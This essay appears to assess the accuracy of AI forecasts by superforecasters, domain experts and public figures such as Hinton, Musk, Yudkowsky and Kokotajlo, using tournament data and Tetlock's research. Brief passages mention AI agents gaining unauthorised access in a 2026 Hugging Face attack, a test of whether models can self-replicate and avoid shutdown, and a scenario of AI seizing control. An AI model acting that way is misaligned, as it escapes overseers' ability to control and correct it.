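The groups did not converge. Hadshar reports, in a post written with the institute, that the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. "Extinction" included any fall in the world's population below 5,000. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13 per cent and 12 per cent. Only about 30 participants counted as AI experts, so inviting a few different people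 could have changed the experts' median noticeably.

Doubters in the tournament mostly stressed logistics. They argued that millions of people live in remote places, that an AI would have little reason to spend resources hunting them down, and that people would defend themselves. Those who were more worried replied that an AI could use many methods, including engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains, that it might find new ones if it could improve itself, and that it might need to succeed only once. Much of this debate is about biology, geography and politics, which is a good reason to include generalists.

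The people who were best at reciprocal scoring gave the lowest estimates. The median estimate of extinction risk was 0.088 per cent among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24 per cent among the top fifth of AI experts, who numbered only five. Hadshar points out that the two groups were equally good at predicting what experts would say, and superforecasters did better overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a fairly small social group and had spent years discussing forecasts with each other. Reciprocal scoring rewards people for knowing what the group thinks, whether or not the group is right, so these results don't show that the best judges of the risk were the least afraid.

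Superforecasters still thought AI risk was important, even though they gave it a low probability. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among different threats to humanity, both groups gave the largest share to AI.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, as saying that he noticed nobody with substantial knowledge of machine learning, though he saw only a small fraction of the participants. He also thought that the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions, and that many superforecasters took recent progress for the same kind of hype that had disappointed people before. This was a reasonable guess for someone who knew the history of AI but not the latest results. In an example Steinhardt found, superforecasters initially gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would score above 55 per cent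 on MATH in 2024. They had missed the announcement of Minerva, the Google model that had just reached 50 per cent, and raised their forecasts a great deal later in the tournament.

### The first results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

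On AI, however, there was a clear difference. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
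| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Brier scores show how bad the Olympiad forecasts were. For a single event that happened, the score is the squared gap between the probability and 1:

superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95

domain experts: (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84.

The worst possible score is 1. Answering 50 per cent would have earned 0.25, and superforecasters averaged 0.081 across the questions in Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

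By this measure both groups did badly, and the experts were only slightly better. The experts look better under Bayes's rule. They had thought the result 8.6 / 2.3, or about 3.7, times as likely as the superforecasters had, so an official should shift trust towards them by that factor. But an education minister in 2022 would have heard from either group that the event was very unlikely.

A single miss is weak evidence against a forecaster, since anyone who gives a 2.3 per cent chance to each of a hundred unrelated events should expect about two of them to happen. Here all four results were better than the superforecasters expected, but the same improvements in language models raised every score, so the four misses are not independent.

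Superforecasters did worse than experts on AI but seem to have made up the difference on other questions, including those about climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts had forecast 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. Superforecasters were more cautious than experts about new technology in both fields, which made them more accurate on these climate questions but less accurate on AI. Officials who looked only at overall scores would have missed this difference between fields.

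### Trend lines and crowds

Individual participants, whether superforecasters or experts, were no more accurate than two simple rules, which were to forecast no change and to extend the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Always forecasting that there will be no nuclear attack, for example, is accurate until one happens. People who think hard about each question also find reasons to depart from the trend, and most of those reasons are wrong when the quantity changes slowly.

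Trend lines can also work for AI when there is enough history to draw one. The institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing comparison of human and AI forecasters. When it published the superforecasters' average of 0.081, the best AI model scored 0.101, and models were improving by about 0.016 a year. Dividing the gap by the rate gives

(0.101 − 0.081) / 0.016 = 1.25 years.

Using its full data, the Forecasting Research Institute projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI systems had probably done so by July 2026. In 2021 the MATH benchmark was new and researchers had tested only a few models on it, so Steinhardt's forecasters had hardly any trend to extend.

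The median forecast in the 2022 tournament was far better than the typical participant's, by roughly one standard deviation. The reason is easiest to see with averages, for which there is an exact rule:

squared error of the average guess = average squared error of the individual guesses − spread of the guesses,

where the spread is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own average. Suppose an AI system scores 65 on a test, and two people had guessed 40 and 80. Their squared errors are 625 and 225, which average 425. Each guess is 20 away from their average of 60, so the spread is 400 and the average guess has a squared error of only 25. If they had guessed 40 and 50 instead, their individual errors would be just as large, but the spread would be 25 and the average guess would have a squared error of 400.

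Taking the median forecast helps when forecasters make different mistakes, but does little when they all make the same one. The median in the 2022 tournament could therefore be more accurate than most of the forecasters and still be badly wrong about the Olympiad. It also did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

Larger collections of forecasts fit this pattern. A study of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms found that the crowd's probabilities generally matched how often events happened in 12 subject areas, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas (EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026)). An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had also underestimated progress on AI benchmarks.

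### Accurate people who disagreed about extinction

The organisers of the 2022 tournament had hoped to use the early questions to find out whose estimates of extinction risk deserved more trust. They divided the 169 participants into four groups by their accuracy on questions resolved by 2025, and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero.

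A smaller project suggests why. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people for an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out where they disagree. Eleven were sceptics about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters. The other 11 were experts concerned about AI risk, whom the institute found through the effective altruism community, including Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so neither side's forecasts represent those of experts or superforecasters in general.

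The sceptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but neither had changed its view much. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4, not because of anything the sceptics had told them.

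The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a typical gap between the two sides from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

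The sceptics' own numbers help to explain this small effect. They gave the finding about a 1 per cent chance, and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 per cent. For these figures to be consistent, their estimate without the finding must be about 0.09 per cent, because

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.09% ≈ 0.1%.

A sceptic would multiply their estimate of the risk by ten after a positive finding, but was almost certain that there would be no such finding and that their estimate would stay the same. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face matched part of the crux, because agents obtained access that nobody had given them, but it did not show that they could copy themselves and avoid shutdown.

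Most of the disagreement was about later events. Both groups gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from what had happened to large mammals after humans arrived. These starting points make little difference to a forecast of next year's test scores, so forecasting those scores well is poor evidence for either.

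The sceptics put the probability of a wider set of terrible outcomes within a thousand years at 30 per cent, close to the concerned group's 40 per cent. Several sceptics did not consider themselves complacent. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

People on each side also said that one of the most informative things they could learn by 2030 was whether their own peers had changed their minds, so the 11 opinions on each side were not independent.

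Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* had a similar result for the arrival of human-level AI. People who expected machines to be able to do every job by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The survey had 421 participants, and Ajeya Cotra came third. Most worked in AI and had five years' experience or less, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 per cent chance that machines able to do every job would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their median forecast of the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. They underestimated AI's score on a hacking test, predicting 62 per cent when it reached 82, and the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, predicting $16 billion when it was $30.4 billion.

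### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began surveying its panel of 339 experts in June 2025, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy and colleagues chose experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult, so the experts' median forecasts roughly show what a well-advised official would have heard. Computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers gave much the same forecasts, which suggests that choosing among these professions would have made little difference.

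The panel has already had one large surprise. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts the experts made between 18 August and 15 September 2025 about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics that each carry a $1 million reward. Only one had been solved by then. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help to, by 2040, and a quarter of the experts put it below 30 per cent. In November 2026 mathematicians had a proof of one of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI. If the median expert had spread that 60 per cent evenly over the period, only about 5 points would have fallen before that date. The experts were right that it would probably happen, but most can't have expected it so soon.

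By spring 2026 the superforecasters had come to expect faster AI progress than the experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that their median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, was 2047, three years before the experts'. They also expected AI to complete programming tasks that take a person eight hours, with 80 per cent reliability, by 2028, while the experts said 2030. Since the previous summer the superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by about twice as much as the experts had. Readiness to change one's mind is among the habits forecasting researchers value most, and the superforecasters seem to have shown it here. But both groups were still slow to adjust to AI's progress. They predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to do tasks of about three and a half hours with 80 per cent reliability. Before the survey closed, METR reported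 that an Anthropic model had reached three hours and six minutes.

The next survey, in May and June, covered the risks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster gave a 70 per cent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, while the median expert gave 62 per cent. Superforecasters were therefore not more sceptical than experts about every AI risk. The large disagreement of 2022 was about events that would kill a great part of humanity.

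The table compares forecasts that AI will kill more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow until 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid until 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

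*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the panel's experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050, without assuming any particular speed of progress. Many of the experts surveyed in 2022 had published on catastrophic risks, and the panel is made up mostly of different people, so the lower figure for 2050 does not mean anyone became less worried. The last two rows are more informative, because the same experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely if AI advanced quickly. Their forecasts therefore depend on the pace of AI, which forecasters of every kind had tended to underestimate.

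### From geopolitics to AI

A forecaster with a good record on elections and wars probably looks up how often similar events have happened, avoids overconfidence and changes an estimate when the news changes. These habits are useful on any subject, and they help to explain why superforecasters with no training in AI did about as well overall as specialists in 2022, and far better than the public.

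The same record is much weaker evidence that someone knows how fast AI will improve. To predict whether a government will fall, forecasters can usually start from how often earlier governments fell, but nobody can count how often a new kind of intelligence has appeared. Questions in geopolitical tournaments also tend to have answers within about a year, so they give forecasters no practice at predicting 2050 or 2100. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls for research on how the success of AI systems at forecasting declines as questions become less like the traditional ones. How human forecasters' success declines on such questions is also largely unknown.

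The next large group of answers from the 2022 tournament is due in 2030. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent. The result will favour the experts by a factor of nine if he has, but the superforecasters by only 0.99 / 0.91, or about 1.09, if he hasn't, in which case officials will learn little about which group to trust.

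## Did fame go with accuracy?

Few people could name a superforecaster, but reporters and committees kept returning to the same well-known experts. Philip Tetlock's earlier research gives a reason to worry about this habit. Among the political experts whose forecasts he scored, those who appeared most in the news tended to be less accurate than their colleagues.

Tetlock's own summary, *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* (University of Pennsylvania), reports that 284 experts made 28,000 predictions for the project between 1984 and 2003. They included officials, professors and journalists, and their politics ranged from Marxist to libertarian. They typically gave a probability to each of three possible outcomes, which probably explains why Begley's *Why Pundits Get Things Wrong* counts 82,361 predictions. Collins's *Expert Political Judgment* reports that the experts did better than Berkeley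 undergraduates, but barely better than someone who gave every outcome a 33 per cent chance. Begley adds that a doctorate or access to classified information made no difference to accuracy, but that more famous experts were less accurate.

The link between fame and accuracy had many exceptions. Stafforini's *quotes balance foxes and hedgehogs* reproduces a passage from Tetlock's book about experts who tended to argue "on the one hand" and "on the other". They were less overconfident than other experts (a correlation of 0.37) and received less media attention (0.28). This way of thinking therefore accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation in media attention. An official could infer very little about a particular expert from frequent television appearances.

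Tetlock explains the pattern with two types of thinker borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" apply one big theory to everything, while "foxes" draw on many ideas and qualify their conclusions. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he imagines a television producer choosing between two experts on Saudi Arabia, one who confidently predicts a fundamentalist coup and one who thinks that not much will change. The producer will choose the expert who predicts the coup. Overconfident experts may also seek publicity more eagerly, so the media may not be solely responsible.

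Hedgehogs did worse partly because they predicted too much change. Tetlock, in *The problem with punditry*, reports that "doomsters" gave bleak scenarios a 70 per cent chance on average, but only 12 per cent of them happened. "Boomsters" gave rosy scenarios 65 per cent, and 15 per cent happened. A forecaster who gave exactly 70 per cent every time to events that happened 12 per cent of the time would have a Brier score of

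0.12 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.88 × 0.7² ≈ 0.44,

much worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50 per cent.

Hedgehogs were also slower to learn from their mistakes. After a failed forecast, they changed their minds by 19 per cent of the amount that Bayes's rule requires, while foxes changed theirs by 59 per cent, according to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*.

Dan Gardner and Tetlock accept, in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), that hedgehogs predict the rare, dramatic events that cautious people miss, as their defenders argue, but add that they also raise a high rate of false alarms. A government might reasonably accept those false alarms if missing a disaster would do far more harm than preparing for one that never comes. Hedgehogs were still less accurate overall, and LeCompte notes that no reasonable bonus for bold successes brought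 their scores level with those of more cautious forecasters.

### How far the finding applies to AI

Bryan Caplan, the economist who bet that AI would not get A grades on his exams, objects in *Tackling Tetlock* that Tetlock chose difficult and controversial questions. He argues that leaving out questions the experts would have found too easy made them look worse than they are on matters where their field agrees. This objection matters less for AI risk, because officials needed help with the questions on which experts disagreed.

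A bigger difference is that in Tetlock's data things usually stayed much as they were, so anyone who predicted upheaval tended to score worse, but AI's abilities improved faster than most forecasters expected. When Clara Collier, an editor at *Asterisk*, interviewed the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo in 2026, she recalled reading that the "crazy bullish futurists" had been right about AI more often than sensible moderates. She counted herself among the moderates and reluctantly agreed (Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*). A cautious style that worked well for forecasting coups could therefore lead someone to underestimate AI.

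Some of Tetlock's experts became well known by commenting on politics on television, whereas Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun were famous first for their science. Reporters may have picked Hinton and LeCun for reasons that had nothing to do with how confident they sounded.

### Seven public figures

The table lists two statements made before 2025 by each of seven people, one that held up and one that did not. Some of the seven were optimistic about AI, some sceptical and some alarmed.

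| Person | Held up | Did not hold up |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | From the 1980s: neural networks are the way to build AI | 2016: AI will outperform radiologists within five years, or ten at most |
| Elon Musk | 2011: rockets can be made to land and fly again | 2019: Tesla will have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 |
| Yann LeCun | 2016: AI will do most of its learning from data that nobody has labelled | 2022: a model trained only on text will never learn that an object moves with the table it sits on |
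| Gary Marcus | December 2022: GPT-4 will still state falsehoods fluently | March 2022: deep learning is hitting a wall |
| Rodney Brooks | 2018: driverless taxis will not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 | 2018: no driverless taxi service in a major US city will let riders choose where to start and stop before 2032 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2022: at least a 16 per cent chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 | 2001: his own small team will build a superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020 |
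| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2021: by 2025 developers will care less about making models bigger than about letting them run longer before answering | 2021: AI propaganda will help split the internet into rival political camps by 2026 |

Hinton made his remark about radiologists on stage in Toronto with Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, another leading AI researcher. Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that neither challenged it. Hinton called the outcome "completely obvious", but by 2025 the average American radiologist earned $571,000 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016 (Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*). Its radiologists used AI widely. One had helped develop a tool that saved her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image (The Star's *Your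 AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025)).

In 2025 Hinton admitted that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*). "Right, but too early" is one of seven excuses that Tetlock heard from experts whose forecasts had failed, though it may still be true here. But Hinton had also said that people should stop training radiologists, and that advice depended on the timing. Hospitals that followed it in 2016 would have been short of radiologists ten years later.

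Musk's forecast was further off. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front seat. It also lists 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. None of the 18 that were due by the end of 2025 had come true. Brooks runs a robotics company and dislikes hype, but he credits Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, with growth he had not foreseen. Its Falcon 9 rocket went from 46 launches in its first eight years to 582 by January 2026.

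LeCun and Marcus underestimated what language models would learn to do, but each was right about something important. In 2016 LeCun compared intelligence to a cake, in which learning from unlabelled data was the cake and learning from rewards only the cherry on top. Developers trained the first successful chatbots roughly that way, mostly on unlabelled data and much less on rewards, though learning from rewards has since become much more important. Marcus correctly expected GPT-4 to keep inventing facts, and models still did so in 2026. An official who dismissed him because of his essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" would have missed a good warning about reliability.

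### The man who marks his own work

Brooks, a roboticist whose former company makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, is unusual because he invites people to check his forecasts. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has scored them every year since. He plans to continue until 2050.

Brooks thinks his predictions have done well and were, if anything, too optimistic. He predicted that electric cars would not make up 30 per cent of American car sales before 2027, and in 2025 they were below 8.5 per cent. He also expected the next big thing in AI to arrive no earlier than 2023 and to be based on an already published paper. Large language models fitted this description, but he admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing.

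Many of Brooks's predictions take the form "no earlier than" a certain year, which makes them easier to get right, because they are correct even if the invention never arrives. They were still informative in 2018, when executives were promising earlier dates, but Brooks gave no probabilities, so readers can't tell how confident he was in each one.

Brooks also decides what counts as a failure. By January 2025 Waymo, Google's sister company, had a taxi service in San Francisco that looked like the one he had not expected before 2032. Brooks does not count it as a clear miss, because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck. The cars do rely on that help. During a power cut in December 2025, they blocked junctions while they waited for people to confirm that they could pass the dark traffic lights. But a passenger in 2018 who heard "driverless taxi" would probably have pictured something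 very like a Waymo. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks is stricter with himself and allows taxis with remote help to count against his forecast about 50 cities, though that forecast is still almost certain to hold.

### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky did more than almost anyone to spread concern about AI risk, and by 2022 he was writing as if human extinction were nearly certain. That year, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel examined Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts to judge how much weight his current one deserved.

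Garfinkel identified two predictions by Yudkowsky that were clearly wrong. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and he expected it to destroy humanity unless superhuman AI came first. Two years later, he thought his own small team would build that AI, probably by about 2010. Garfinkel also criticised Yudkowsky's position in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined that a few programmers with modest computers would have a crucial insight, and that their AI would then rewrite itself and soon transform the world. Since then, progress has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data, which is consistent with Hanson's position.

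Garfinkel calls his examples "cherry-picked" and says a complete review would make Yudkowsky look better. He concedes that Yudkowsky was only about 20 in 1999, but thinks the old forecast is relevant because it closely resembles the new one. In both, Yudkowsky was far more certain than other people that a new technology would soon kill everyone.

Some readers replied that an original thinker can be worth following even if his probabilities are too extreme. One suggested correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still giving his worldview a lot of weight, instead of preferring cautious researchers who say little that is new. This is good advice for someone looking for ideas to investigate, but it is less useful to an official who needs a probability, because nobody knows how large the correction should be. Garfinkel later wrote that he should have either dropped the post's overall claim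 about how far to defer to Yudkowsky or defended it more explicitly.

A list of failed forecasts would leave out Yudkowsky's relative success on the Mathematical Olympiad. In early 2022 he and Paul Christiano published their estimates of the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard by the end of 2025. Christiano put it at 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at 16 per cent or more. AI reached that standard in July 2025, which by Bayes's rule favours Yudkowsky's estimate by a factor of at least two. He was also closer than the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. But this was a single question about mathematics, and even he thought the event unlikely.

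### An accurate essay by an unknown author

Few people outside the field had heard of Daniel Kokotajlo in August 2021, when he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story about the next five years of AI. More than a year before ChatGPT was released, it described chatbots with paying users, models that write notes to themselves before answering, and restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like so far* (2025) extracts 35 predictions for the years 2022 to 2024 and judges 19 of them completely correct, nine partly right or ambiguous, and seven wrong. The share judged completely correct fell from seven out of nine for 2022 to seven out of 16 for 2024. The evaluator took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, so the exact figures mean little. One reader thought a prediction that hype would fade in 2024 was "completely on the money", although the evaluator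 had singled it out as one of the worst.

Kokotajlo was weaker on how society would react. He expected far more AI propaganda than anyone has detected, though the true amount is hard to know, and he told Collier that he "basically missed" on this. He also thought new factories would end the chip shortage by 2024, and he underestimated how many people would use chatbots.

Kokotajlo became famous later, after he left OpenAI in 2024 and led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that ends with AI powerful enough to take control from people. *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post by one of his co-authors, says of his older essay that "He got it all right", then lists exceptions. The newer scenario has been less accurate on speed. His own organisation, the AI Futures Project, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that events were moving at roughly 58 to 66 per cent of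 the pace the scenario described, or 75 per cent when it averaged over individual predictions.

Fame did not necessarily make Kokotajlo a worse forecaster. People rediscovered the 2021 essay because it had turned out so well, and any forecaster's best work probably owes something to luck that will not be repeated (regression to the mean). *AI 2027* attracted attention before anyone could check its predictions, so readers did not choose it for its accuracy.

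### Why the list can't give a correlation

We can't tell from these seven people, even roughly, whether fame goes with accuracy, because all of them are well known now and there is no obscure group to compare them with. Famous people also leave more statements behind. Musk has made so many public forecasts that someone could fill a page with only his failures or only his successes.

People also record successes and failures unevenly. Suppose that famous experts are right 60 per cent of the time, but critics are five times as likely to write down a failure as a success. The ratio of right to wrong statements on a list will be

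60 × 1 : 40 × 5 = 60 : 200,

so the experts will appear to be right only 23 per cent of the time. Now suppose that unknown forecasters are right 10 per cent of the time, and that people are 50 times as likely to remember their successes, because nobody has a reason to dig up a stranger's mistakes. The ratio becomes

10 × 50 : 90 × 1 = 500 : 90,

and the unknown forecasters appear to be right 85 per cent of the time. The list would then make the worse group look much better.

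The same problem affects Kokotajlo's essay. If hundreds of people had written detailed stories in 2021 about the future of AI, one of them would probably have done well by luck. Very few people wrote one, and his essay made dozens of separate claims, so luck is unlikely to explain all of its accuracy. But nobody has collected and scored the other stories.

### A study that could answer the question

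Researchers would need to decide whom to include before looking at anyone's forecasts. They could start with everyone who presented work at a major AI conference in 2016 or testified about AI that year, count each person's news mentions over the previous 12 months, and then pick people at random from those with many, few and no mentions. They would need to measure fame first because a forecaster can become famous by being right.

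The best way to compare these people would be to ask them all the same questions and wait, as Tetlock did. To study the past, researchers would have to use old statements, taking an equal number at random from each person and leaving out people who had made too few. Some statements are much easier to get right than others. *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like so far* scores each prediction from 0 to 2 for correctness and from 1 to 5 for difficulty, where 1 means that people already knew it and 5 means that there was no trend to follow. Judges should not know who made a statement, and they should rate its difficulty without knowing the outcome, to avoid hindsight bias.

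AI could do much of the searching. In the same evaluation, OpenAI's o3-mini proposed 29 predictions, 23 of them valid, and found two that the human reader had missed. It was much worse at marking predictions, partly because it could not search the web, and it marked one about 2030 that could not yet be judged. Newer models are more capable, and *How did Leo do* (2026) relied largely on Claude to check a well-known 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. But a model may recognise a famous author from the text alone, even if the name is hidden.

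The sample would also have to be much larger than seven. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of size r at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, researchers need about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh r)² + 3

people, where artanh is a standard function that is close to r when r is small. If fame and accuracy had a correlation of −0.28, the same size as the link that Tetlock found between limelight and style of thinking, the study would need about 98 people. For a correlation of −0.1 it would need almost 800. With only seven people, even a correlation of −0.7 would not be statistically significant.

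Persuading famous experts to enter a forecasting contest would be difficult. Gardner and Tetlock say that a celebrated commentator has little to gain from a fair contest, since even a good result would probably fall short of what admirers expect. Hanson complains in Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* (2011) that funders of prestigious scholars show little interest in paying for contests big enough to attract those scholars. Researchers could still score the public statements of experts who refused, but this would give them fewer usable forecasts, since Tetlock found that pundits usually avoid saying anything definite enough to check.
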